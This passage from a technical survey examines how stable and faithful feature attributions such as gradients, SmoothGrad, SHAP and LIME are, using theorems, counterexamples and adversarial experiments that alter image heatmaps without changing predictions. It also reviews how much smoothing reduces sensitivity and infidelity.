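Smoothing multiplies every score by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.65 for $\sigma=1$. This moves the attribution away from the gradient and increases its max-sensitivity by 65 per cent. The first theorem of Yeh and colleagues still holds, with equality. The sensitivity after smoothing equals the average sensitivity nearby, which for this function is always higher than the sensitivity at $x$. The cubic and the exponential are both unbounded, so neither the limit of $2F/\sigma^2$ from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* nor the frequency integrals apply to them.

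In one dimension and for small σ, a Taylor expansion shows that smoothing changes the gradient from $f'$ to roughly $f'+\tfrac12\sigma^2f'''$, so the gradient's rate of change goes from $f''$ to roughly $f''+\tfrac12\sigma^2f''''$. Smoothing reduces the size of this rate only where $f''$ and $f''''$ have opposite signs. For a sine wave, they have opposite signs wherever they aren't zero. For the cubic, $f''''$ is zero everywhere, so smoothing leaves the rate unchanged. For the exponential, $f''$ and $f''''$ are equal, so smoothing increases it.

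Tadesse and colleagues found the same pattern by experiment. They used sums of such functions over three features, on a grid of 100 values per feature between −5 and 5, and varied the width of the noise. For the cubic, widening the noise lowered SmoothGrad's faithfulness but didn't change its robustness. For the exponential and for $\sin(e^{x/10})$, it made both worse. The sine has no ripple to average away on this grid, because $e^{x/10}$ runs only from 0.61 to 1.65, about a sixth of a full cycle. Their measure of robustness compares the explanations of all pairs of points on the grid, however far apart, and they caution that earlier findings about smoothing and local Lipschitz constants may not carry over to it. This choice of measure doesn't affect the results for the cubic and the exponential, because the formulas above hold for every pair of inputs.

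The effect of smoothing also depends on the metric. Relative output stability doesn't change when all attribution scores are multiplied by a constant, so by that measure smoothing does no harm to the exponential. It improves the cubic, because the added constant makes every relative change smaller. Removal scores stay the same, because on these sums neither the added constant nor the multiplier alters the order of the features. Under infidelity, SmoothGrad of width σ is still the best attribution for Gaussian perturbations of the same width, so smoothing makes the exponential's attribution more faithful and less robust, the reverse of what is usually claimed.

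Explanations of the cubic can be made more robust by moving them away from the gradient, but SmoothGrad doesn't achieve this, because no smoothing width reduces the average squared difference between explanations. Tadesse and colleagues instead search directly for the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Their measure weights all pairs of points equally, so the solution is to move every gradient the same fraction of the way towards the average gradient of the whole grid. Moving halfway cuts the average squared difference between explanations to a quarter, and gives a mean squared gradient distance equal to a quarter of the gradient's variance over the grid.

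## Proofs about how stable an attribution can be for a given model

Smoothing left the gradient of the cubic as unsteady as before. How much any gradient can change depends on the model's curvature. Let $K$ be the largest curvature anywhere in a ball around $x$, measured by the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 f$, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For any $y$ in the ball, adding up the changes along the straight line from $x$ to $y$ gives

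$$\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1\nabla^2 f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)(y-x)\,dt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\|\le K\|y-x\|.$$

The gradient's max-sensitivity at radius $r$ is therefore at most $Kr$. The product $x_1x_2$ has curvature 1 everywhere and attains the bound, which is why its gradient moved by exactly 0.1 when the input moved by 0.1.

Bounding how much the gradient can change within a ball around $x$ requires the maximum curvature over the whole ball. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* uses only the curvature at $x$ and drops the higher terms of a Taylor expansion, so it gives an approximation, not a bound. For example, the curvature of $x+0.1\sin(10x)$ is zero at $x=0$, so the approximation predicts no change in the gradient, but the gradient falls from 2 to 1.54 within a radius of 0.1. Yeh and colleagues use the maximum over the ball, which is 8.4 in this example,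 so the gradient can change by at most 0.84.

A model with low curvature has a gradient that is faithful as well as robust, much as a linear model does. The gradient predicts the effect of a perturbation $I$ with an error of at most $K\|I\|^2/2$, provided that the ball contains $x-I$, so its infidelity is at most $\tfrac14K^2\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4$. Yeh and colleagues give a valid but looser bound, with $\tfrac12$ in place of $\tfrac14$. The function $Kx^2/2$ attains the bound with $\tfrac14$.

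Networks built from softplus units, a rounded version of the ReLU, always have finite curvature. Yeh and colleagues bound it by a quarter of the product of the squared norms of the weight matrices, but this bound is too small for networks with more than one layer. For two layers with one unit each and weights 1 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.0025, while the curvature at zero is 0.0136. Each layer contributes its own term to the second derivative, and the formula includes only the last layer's. A corrected bound still depends only on the weights.

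### Networks with kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between pieces, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant $K$ across a boundary. Second derivatives can't be used to bound these jumps because they are zero wherever they exist.

Yeh and colleagues construct an example with two features, $a$ and $b$. Let $n$ be the distance $|a-b|$ rounded down to a whole number, and let

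$$f(a,b)=\begin{cases}\max(a,b)-n/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even,}\\ \min(a,b)+(n+1)/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

This staircase function is continuous, and its gradient is always $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Moving from $(20,\,11.9)$ to $(20,\,12.1)$ raises the output from 16 to 16.1 but changes the gradient from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The gradient would change just as much between two inputs a millionth apart on either side of $b=12$.

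A limit on how fast a model's output changes does little to limit how fast its gradient changes. Let $L$ be the model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change. The gradient's length is then at most $L$ and its max-sensitivity at most $2L$, but the $2L$ limit doesn't shrink with the radius. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* contains a theorem that the gradient's Lipschitz constant $K$ is of order $L$, but the proof only establishes a limit of $2L$ divided by the distance between $x$ and the worst nearby input, and that distance can be arbitrarily small. The theorem can fail even for a smooth model. For example, $f(x)=\sin(100x)/100$ has $L=1$ and $K=100$, and a higher frequency $k$ in $\sin(kx)/k$ raises $K$ without changing $L$.

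### Methods that remove features

SHAP and occlusion compare outputs and take no derivatives, so a limit on the rate of change of the output is enough for them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le g\cdot h\cdot\|x-y\|,$$

where $g$ depends on how the method removes features and $h$ on how it turns the resulting outputs into scores. If the method fills in fixed values, or values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features, then $g=L$. For SHAP and occlusion $h=2\sqrt d$, with $d$ the number of features.

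The proof uses the fact that, with any set of features removed, the output still changes at a rate of at most $L$. Each SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\|x-y\|$, and the vector of $d$ scores changes by at most $2\sqrt d\,L\|x-y\|$. RISE averages the outputs over the sets that contain a feature, without taking differences, so it avoids the factor of 2 and has $h=\sqrt d$.

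On the staircase function, with zero as the fill-in value, SHAP gives $(10,\,6)$ at $(20,\,11.9)$ and $(10,\,6.1)$ at $(20,\,12.1)$. Between these two points, the gradient jumps by 1.41, while the SHAP scores change by 0.1, which is within the theorem's upper bound of 0.57.

The factor $\sqrt d$ is a problem for images. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has $h=448$, and Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. The Banzhaf value avoids this factor. It uses the same differences as the Shapley value but gives every set of features equal weight. Lin and colleagues calculate that its scores move by at most $2^{1-d/2}$ times the length of the vector of changes in all $2^d$ outputs. Each change is at most $L\|x-y\|$, so the vector's length is at most $2^{d/2}L\|x-y\|$. The scores therefore move by at most $2L\|x-y\|$, which gives $h=2$ for any number of features, although their theorem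 lists $2\sqrt d$ for this method too. The same calculation doesn't help the Shapley value, because it gives a bound worse than $2\sqrt d$ when there are more than six features.

LIME fits the scheme, but its factor depends on the weighting, the penalty and whether the fit has an intercept, so Lin and colleagues give no single number. (With suitable settings LIME turns into SHAP, occlusion or the Banzhaf value.)

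Some researchers find it more informative to replace removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. In that case $g=L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ is Lin and colleagues' symbol for how fast the distribution of the removed features can change with the remaining features. $M$ is zero if the features are independent, but it can be large if two columns are near copies of each other, because a small change in one shifts the values that the method fills in for the other.

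A companion theorem shows that if two models' outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, their SHAP or occlusion scores differ by at most $2\sqrt d\,\epsilon$. This bound is relevant to training stability. Gradients have no such guarantee. For example, the functions $x$ and $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but their gradients can differ by 1.

### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

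These bounds need $L$ to hold over the whole input space, where it is hard to compute and often very large. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the worst case by a probability. They define the astuteness of an attribution method as

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\mathbb{P}\big[\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\lambda\|x-y\|\;\big|\;\|x-y\|\le r\,\big],$$

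where $x$ and $y$ are random inputs from the data. An astuteness of 0.99 means that for one nearby pair in a hundred the explanations differ by more than the limit. Suppose that the model's output changes at a rate of at most $L$ for a share $1-\alpha$ of nearby pairs. Their theorem for SHAP states that its astuteness is then at least $1-\beta$ with $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, the same factor as before.

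The weak point is $\beta$. SHAP queries the model on inputs with some features set to zero, and these may look like nothing in the data. Khan and colleagues say only that $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$, and that it approaches $\alpha$ if inputs with exact zeros are very rare in the data. That can't be right in general, since such data reveal nothing about how the model behaves on masked inputs. Take

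$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,1-x_2)\,\sin(100x_1)$$

and data in which both features lie between 1 and 2. The output is zero for every data point, so $\alpha=0$ for any positive $L$, however small. But with $x_2$ set to zero the output is $\sin(100x_1)$, and the SHAP scores are $\tfrac12\sin(100x_1)$ and $-\tfrac12\sin(100x_1)$. They oscillate wildly while the prediction never moves. The theorem is safe if the smoothness condition also covers the masked inputs.

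Tan and Tian make the broader claim that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically has robust explanations. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a robust model. For SHAP and occlusion, a small $L$ over the whole input space is enough, by the theorem of Lin and colleagues. A model that is steady only on realistic inputs can still have unstable explanations, as the last example shows. For gradients, a small $L$ isn't enough even over the whole input space, because the curvature must also be low. For example, the output of $\sin(100x)/100$ is very robust, since it always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its gradient swings between −1 and 1.

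### When a sensitive attribution must be unfaithful

The triangle inequality gives an exact form of the companion result of Yeh and colleagues, that an overly sensitive attribution must have large infidelity somewhere nearby. Let $D_x=f(x)-f(x-I)$ again be the true drop at $x$ under the perturbation $I$. The forecasts at $x$ and $y$ differ by $I^\top(\phi(x)-\phi(y))$ and the true drops by $D_x-D_y$. Any excess of the first difference over the second has to appear as forecast error at $x$, at $y$ or at both:

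$$\sqrt{\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,x)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,y)}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top(\phi(x)-\phi(y)))^2\big]}-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(D_x-D_y)^2\big]}.$$

The staircase function illustrates the inequality. If the perturbation raises $b$ by 4, the output rises from 16 to 18 at $(20,\,11.9)$ and from 16.1 to 18.1 at $(20,\,12.1)$, so the true change is 2 both times. The gradient forecasts a rise of 0 at the first input and 4 at the second. The right-hand side is 4, and each forecast is off by exactly 2, so the bound is tight. The attribution $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ correctly forecasts 2 at both inputs. Yeh and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad over a very wide neighbourhood comes close to this attribution.

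Here, greater robustness is a precondition for faithfulness, which is the opposite of the conflict found with gradient distance. But the inequality does not justify making attributions ever steadier. It imposes no constraint once the attribution changes no faster than the true drops, so a constant attribution satisfies it however badly it predicts them. It also imposes no constraint for infinitesimal perturbations, where the true drop per unit of perturbation changes exactly as fast as the gradient.

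### Explanations that tell people what to change

Someone whom a model has rejected may want the attribution to show them what to change to be accepted. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, use the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out enough from the background. Let $x$ be the brightness of the person minus that of the background, scaled so that the site accepts a picture when $|x|\ge1$. The person can then be accepted by being either much lighter or much darker than the background.

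Suppose a user can change $x$ by at most $\delta=1.5$. Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards some acceptable input within reach whenever there is one. Only its direction matters. A user at $x=-0.8$ can reach −1 but not 1, so the attribution there must be negative. At $x=0.8$ it must be positive. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the user can reach both −1 and 1, so the attribution can have either sign. It can't be zero, because that would recommend no change to a user who could be accepted by changing. A continuous attribution must pass through zero to go from negative to positive, so no attribution for this classifier is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

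The conflict depends on how far users can move. If $\delta$ is below 1, people in the middle can't reach either side, so the attribution can pass through zero there without failing anyone. If $\delta$ is 2 or more, every rejected user can reach the left side, so the attribution can always point left, shrinking to zero at $x=1$. For this classifier the impossibility holds exactly when $1\le\delta<2$. The general theorem instead starts with $\delta$ and the goal. For every $\delta$, and for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is some continuous model for which no attribution has both properties. The goal must be neither unattainable nor already met by everyone, and the input space must be large enough for the construction. The theorem doesn't show that all models are like this, though Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial ones to be.

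The theorem shows less than its title suggests about how much robustness is lost. The attribution $\phi(x)=x$ is continuous and gives correct advice to everybody except the user at exactly $x=0$. Setting $\phi(0)=0.001$ fixes that but introduces a jump of 0.001, which makes the local Lipschitz constant infinite at $x=0$ but has a negligible effect on max-sensitivity. The loss becomes substantial if the attribution must also state the size of the change. The smallest change that leads to acceptance jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at $x=0$, so people on either side get opposite advice.

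This is not a theorem about faithfulness either. The site measures contrast as $x^2$, whose gradient is $2x$. The gradient has a gradient distance of zero, changes steadily and equals SmoothGrad, but it does not help the user at $x=0$, where it is zero. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a picture where the person barely differed from the background. The gradient methods returned zero for every pixel, LIME (with the person and the background as its two features) gave every pixel the same positive score, and SHAP gave a tiny negative one. None of these attributions showed that darkening the background would be enough.

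There are several ways out, each of which gives up an assumption.

- If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, for instance all $x\ge1$, the nearest acceptable input changes continuously with $x$, and the step towards it is both continuous and recourse sensitive. This covers linear classifiers but few others.
- The explanation can list several options. A site that always reports both edges of the rejected range, −1 and 1, gives the same answer to everyone, and it is correct. Fokkema and colleagues suggest notions of continuity for sets that would suit such explanations.
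- The explanation can use a different feature. In terms of contrast, the advice is simply to increase it, which is robust and correct. The user still has to work out how.
- One can accept jumps at a few inputs. Fokkema and colleagues warn that few inputs may still mean many people, because everyone near a jump has a near neighbour with a very different explanation.

For a single feature, they also identify exactly which models have the problem. Leaving aside users who are already satisfied, a continuous attribution exists if and only if every user who has an option can be assigned a move, left or right, to a point within reach, so that the group moving left and the group moving right don't touch.

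### What a robust gradient reveals about the model

Robustness also affects how much one can learn from a single explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from a set of models that a reader considers possible. The prediction at $x$ narrows the set, and the explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative only if it leaves a less complex set than the prediction alone does, so ruling out a few functions is not enough. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in the set can fit random noise.

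A gradient is uninformative by this definition if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable. A differentiable function can have any slope at $x$ and curve away immediately, so the slope at $x$ doesn't restrict the function's values elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the reader also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small enough.

The curvature bound explains why. If $K$ limits the curvature, then

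$$\big|f(y)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)^\top(y-x)\big|\le\tfrac12K\|y-x\|^2.$$

Suppose that the output at $x$ is 0 and the slope is 1. With $K=1$, the output a distance of 0.1 to the right must lie between 0.095 and 0.105. With $K=1000$, it can be anywhere from −4.9 to 5.1, so the slope is almost useless for predicting it. Günther and colleagues also make explanations informative about nearby outputs, but they do it by having the provider attest that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of $x$. This needs no prior knowledge of the model, but a gradient that is constant over a region means that the model is linear there, so the model's simplicity is now part of the explanation instead of a prior assumption.

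They conclude that explanations of single predictions are uninformative for complex models such as deep networks. The proofs support a narrower claim, because a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function. How informative its gradient is depends on its curvature around realistic inputs, which has to be measured.

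## Experiments that change the attribution without changing the prediction

Attack experiments probe this curvature indirectly. The experimenter starts from a real image and searches for a nearby image with the same prediction but a very different attribution. If such images are easy to find, attributions change quickly around realistic inputs, not only at contrived points.

### The first attacks, 2017 to 2019

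Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017; published at AAAI 2019) introduced attacks of this kind in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They tested the attacks on SqueezeNet, a small image network, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They attacked the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the layers by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and had to leave the predicted label unchanged.

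In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack left the predicted label unchanged but moved the focus of all three methods' heatmaps to a cloud above the truck. Over the whole set, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the 1000 highest-scoring pixels, about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, before and after each image was changed. Random noise of size 8 reduced the average overlap to under 30 per cent for each method, and the deliberate changes reduced it much further. However, the noise hardly altered the general shape of the heatmaps, so pixel overlap may exaggerate how fragile they look to a viewer. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

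They put part of the blame on the number of input features. Take a model $S=g(w^\top x)$ and change every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. To first order, each gradient score then changes by the relative amount

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, tends to grow with the number of features even if the length of $w$ stays fixed. But this amount is the same for every feature. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing, and after that division the map of this model would not move at all. The example explains why a gradient gets longer or shorter, not why a heatmap moves from a truck to a cloud. For that the model needs at least one hidden layer. Their finding that CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller, were harder to attack does fit the argument, though the two networks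 differed as well.

Keeping the predicted label fixed is a weak condition because the class probabilities could still shift substantially, although Ghorbani and colleagues report no significant change in confidence. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) kept the network's whole output vector nearly constant while trying to make one image's heatmap match that of another, randomly chosen image. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, an older and larger network, attacking 100 ImageNet images per method. The methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and three that send scores back through the layers using their own rules.

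The attack worked for all six. In their main example, a picture of a dog gets the heatmap of a cat picture. No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. They scored how similar the images looked afterwards instead of setting a fixed limit per pixel, so the size of the change isn't directly comparable with the limit of 8. They found comparable results on three other networks, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10. They explain the results geometrically. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output, so if it turns a long way between two nearby points on that surface, the surface must bend sharply, and their bound on curvature applies to this bending.

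Summaries of these two papers can overstate their results. Sarpong and Commey credit them with attacks on Grad-CAM, which neither paper lists among its methods. They also credit them with changes of arbitrary size, but for a given network the gradient can't change by more than twice the Lipschitz constant of the output.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched within 0.1 of each input for the largest local Lipschitz ratio, without aiming for a particular heatmap. They also tested LIME, SHAP and occlusion this way. On 100 MNIST digits, small changes to the input affected every method they compared, LIME most. The search doesn't hold the prediction fixed, so some of the high ratios may reflect a real change in the output. In a separate test, they made three noisy copies of one digit by adding Gaussian noise, without searching. The class probability barely moved, but the LIME and occlusion maps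 changed dramatically.

Some of this instability comes from random sampling rather than from the change to the input. LIME draws a new set of altered copies at every call, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out, so two runs on the same image can disagree. The Lipschitz ratio divides the difference between two attributions by the distance between their inputs, so a little sampling noise can produce a huge value when the inputs are close. Running the method twice on the unchanged image would show how much of the instability comes from sampling.

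### Attacks on vision transformers

Two recent studies find the same weakness in vision transformers, though the effects they measure are less dramatic than their abstracts suggest. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks a ResNet-18 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, using only the models' predictions and explanations, not their weights. It measures the change in an explanation by adding up the absolute changes in the scores and dividing by the total size of the original scores, so replacing a heatmap with a blank one counts as a 100 per cent change.

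At one moderate setting, the attack changed the maps of DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs, by 53 per cent on the ResNet and 109 per cent on the transformer, while confidence in the predicted class moved by about 2.4 per cent on both. Pesce and colleagues compare the attack with Gaussian noise at equal strength settings. The attack usually changes the maps more, except at the weakest settings on the ResNet, where noise changes them more. When the two are instead matched by how much they move the confidence, noise changes the maps at least as much as this attack did. Noise that moved the ResNet's confidence by 2.1 per cent changed its maps by 68 per cent, and noise that moved the transformer's confidence by 2.2 per cent changed its maps by 113 per cent. That much noise may be easier to see, but the result suggests that small input changes in most directions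 alter these maps substantially, and that choosing the direction deliberately adds little.

The difference between the two networks also appears under noise. When noise changed the confidence by 0.9 per cent, the maps changed by 50 per cent on the ResNet and by 82 per cent on the transformer, even though the transformer's predictions were steadier under noise.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their heatmap scores each image patch by the similarity between its internal vector and the vector of a word, such as "bench", rather than by a gradient. The attack was meant to shift the heatmap towards something irrelevant, such as the ground. For three transformers on ImageNet, the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55, and the reported change in class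 probability was at most 0.004.

Overlap here is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, so at 0.5 about two thirds of the top patches stayed in the top set. On Flickr30k, another set of photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so the top patches changed little. One of Babadi and Karimipour's control experiments also casts doubt on whether the attack steers the map at all. A version designed only to preserve the prediction left an overlap of 0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack. It therefore changed the top patches more than the full attack did, although they describe its effect on the map as minimal.

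### Fragile map or fragile model

People usually infer from such experiments that the attributions are bad. The premise, as Nielsen and colleagues state it, is that an attribution should change a lot when an attack flips the decision, but not when a small change leaves the decision the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues reject this inference in their discussion, although their title invites it. They point out that the attack changes the input and that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the new input. They conclude that the network is fragile and the method is working correctly. This is indisputable for the plain gradient, since its gradient distance is zero at both inputs. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* illustrates this with a two-feature ReLU network whose output surface has a ridge. Inputs on opposite sides of the ridge have different gradients because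 the output rises in different directions.

A comparison by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggests the same conclusion. On a synthetic dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable ones of a small neural network. The methods were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the model.

A correct map can still do harm or be of little use. Ghorbani and colleagues mention a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has tampered with the scan, the doctor may cut in the wrong place even though the map is exact for the altered scan. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) shows that gradients align better with nearby decision boundaries when those boundaries are smooth, so the gradient of a fragile model is exact but gives a user less information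 about where the decision would change.

The defence also depends on the size of change that the user cares about. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(200x_2).$$

At $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(1,2)$, so the second feature gets the higher score. Moving to $(-0.01,\,0.0079)$, a distance of about 0.013, leaves the output at zero but changes the gradient to $(1,0)$. The attack succeeds because the prediction is the same and the second feature's score has dropped to zero. For each input, the table shows how lowering $x_2$ changes the output and the change expected from the gradient.

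| Input | Gradient | Drop for a step of 0.001 | Forecast | Drop for a step of 0.5 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0)$ | $(1,\,2)$ | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | −0.005 | 1 |
| $(-0.01,\,0.0079)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

For the small step, the model's response changed by a factor of ten and the gradient changed with it. Ghorbani and colleagues are right that the model is fragile in this case, and both maps are correct. For the large step, the model's response hardly changed, because the sine term can never contribute more than 0.02 to a drop. The two maps' forecasts differ by 1, so at least one map must be wrong. Here the original map is wrong, and the attack improved it. A difference between two heatmaps doesn't show which is better, but attack papers tend to treat the first heatmap as the true one and any departure from it as damage.

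### What would separate the cases

One has to measure the model's response as well as the map. Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one, and apply the same perturbations $I$ to both. With $D_x=f(x)-f(x-I)$ as before, the two quantities to compare are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D_x-D_{x'})^2\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top(\phi(x)-\phi(x')))^2\big].$$

If the two are about equal, the model's response has changed roughly as much as the forecasts have, and both maps may be right. If the first is much smaller, at least one map is wrong, by the inequality for overly sensitive attributions. In either case, the infidelity at $x$ and at $x'$ measures how good each map is. This requires only some extra runs of the network on perturbed copies of the two images, and the perturbations must be of a size that matters to the user.

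The main results of the attack papers measure quantities other than faithfulness. Ghorbani and colleagues report labels, pixel overlap and rank correlation. Dombrowski and colleagues report how similar the images, the maps and the outputs are, but no faithfulness score for the manipulated maps. Pesce and colleagues, and Babadi and Karimipour, report how much the map changed and how little the prediction did. An unchanged output doesn't show whether the altered map is less faithful, because $D_x$ also depends on the output at $x-I$, which none of these papers' measures include. Relative output stability doesn't show this either, because it gives every successful attack a poor score, including attacks on the ridge, where the gradient is exact on both sides. The experiments therefore establish that attributions are fragile, but not how often the altered map is less faithful than the original.

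Ghorbani and colleagues' defence is weaker for CLIP. The prediction comes from one vector that summarises the whole image, whereas the heatmap comes from separate patch vectors. The heatmap is not a derivative of the output, so nothing guarantees that it is correct at either image. Babadi and Karimipour call these maps faithful, but that claim would need a separate test.

With simpler models, one can check an explanation against the model itself. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are transparent enough to provide reference scores. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three and the most accurate. These models aren't neural networks, and the result concerns averages over datasets, not individual attacks, but it is direct evidence against treating a ranking of methods by robustness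 as a ranking by faithfulness.

Changing the model rather than the input can also make an attribution misleading. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which the altered model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use for their queries, so the explanations from both methods do not reveal the discrimination. Gradients can be manipulated in a similar way. According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), one can freely choose a function's derivatives perpendicular to the surface where the data lie without changing the function on that surface.

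## Experiments that vary the amount of smoothing

SmoothGrad users must choose the smoothing width σ and the number $n$ of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 and used 50 copies by default. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, describe both settings as empirically tuned, so neither comes from a theory of what the map should show. Researchers often state σ as a fraction of the pixel-value range, and Ye and Farnia use 0.15 in their main comparisons.

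At this noise level, a noisy copy of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1 lies at a Euclidean distance of about 58 from the original. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which changed each value by at most 8 out of 255, can move such an image a distance of at most about 12. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients at points well outside the region that attackers search.

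### The error from using few copies

Let $m$ be the exact SmoothGrad vector and $V$ the mean squared distance between $m$ and the gradient at a single noisy copy. Averaging $n$ independent copies leaves a mean squared error of $V/n$. If two runs on the same image use separate noise, the cosine of the angle between their maps is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+V/(n\|m\|^2)}.$$

Suppose that $V=50\|m\|^2$, so that the gradients at two noisy copies are nearly unrelated, with a cosine of 0.02. Two runs that each average 50 copies then have a cosine of 0.5, which rises to 0.8 with 200 copies and 0.94 with 800.

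The sampling error also makes the map less faithful. On average, it adds $V/n$ to the squared gradient distance and, for Gaussian perturbations of width $s$, $s^2V/n$ to the infidelity. For a fixed σ, extra copies therefore make the map both steadier and more faithful, and the only drawback is the added computing time. Any trade-off between steadiness and faithfulness must come from the choice of σ.

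Bansal and colleagues measured how much $n$ matters on 1735 ImageNet photographs. They compared the 50-copy map with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies, for two ordinary networks and for versions of the same networks that had been trained to withstand adversarial noise. The maps of the noise-resistant versions hardly changed, while those of the ordinary networks changed noticeably. In the photograph with the largest contrast, the similarity was 0.92 for the noise-resistant ResNet and 0.36 for the ordinary one. (The measure is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images.)

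A larger $n$ brings the map closer to the same exact average, so $n$ only needs to be large enough. Bansal and colleagues conclude that $n$ is hard to tune for an accurate explanation, but a simpler reading is that 50 copies are too few for ordinary networks.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* shows how sampling error can be mistaken for a lack of robustness. For each test input, the paper generates ten neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, computes SmoothGrad with a smoothing width of 1, and records the largest distance between the maps. On all three datasets, this distance approached zero as the number of samples $n$ grew. The exact maps of two given inputs differ by a fixed amount, so the distance fell only because sampling error did. A robustness score for SmoothGrad is therefore of little use unless $n$ is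 reported with it.

### What smoothing did to infidelity

Yeh and colleagues smoothed three kinds of attribution: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that lets only positive signals flow back through the network. They used 200 noisy copies of each image. The noise was uniform rather than Gaussian and changed each pixel by at most 0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.12. They averaged each score over 50 images.

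Before measuring max-sensitivity, they rescaled every attribution to length 1, so a fall in sensitivity can't be due to smaller attribution scores. Between two vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of 51 degrees, and a distance of 0.23 to 13 degrees. For infidelity, they multiplied each attribution by the constant that gave it the lowest infidelity.

The table shows the results for the gradient. Yeh and colleagues also computed the attribution that minimises infidelity for each set of perturbations, so readers can calculate how much of the possible reduction smoothing achieved.

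| Data | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Lowest infidelity | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.51 | 63% |
| MNIST, gradient × input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.46 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 2.27 | 15% |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.04 | about 5% |

Smoothing made neither score worse for any method or dataset, which is evidence against the idea that smoothing must reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they say that both scores improved for all methods and datasets. The sensitivity of the gradient on CIFAR-10 didn't change, and neither did the infidelity of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet (0.15 before and after). Integrated Gradients improved on every dataset, though on CIFAR-10 only from 16.03 to 15.90.

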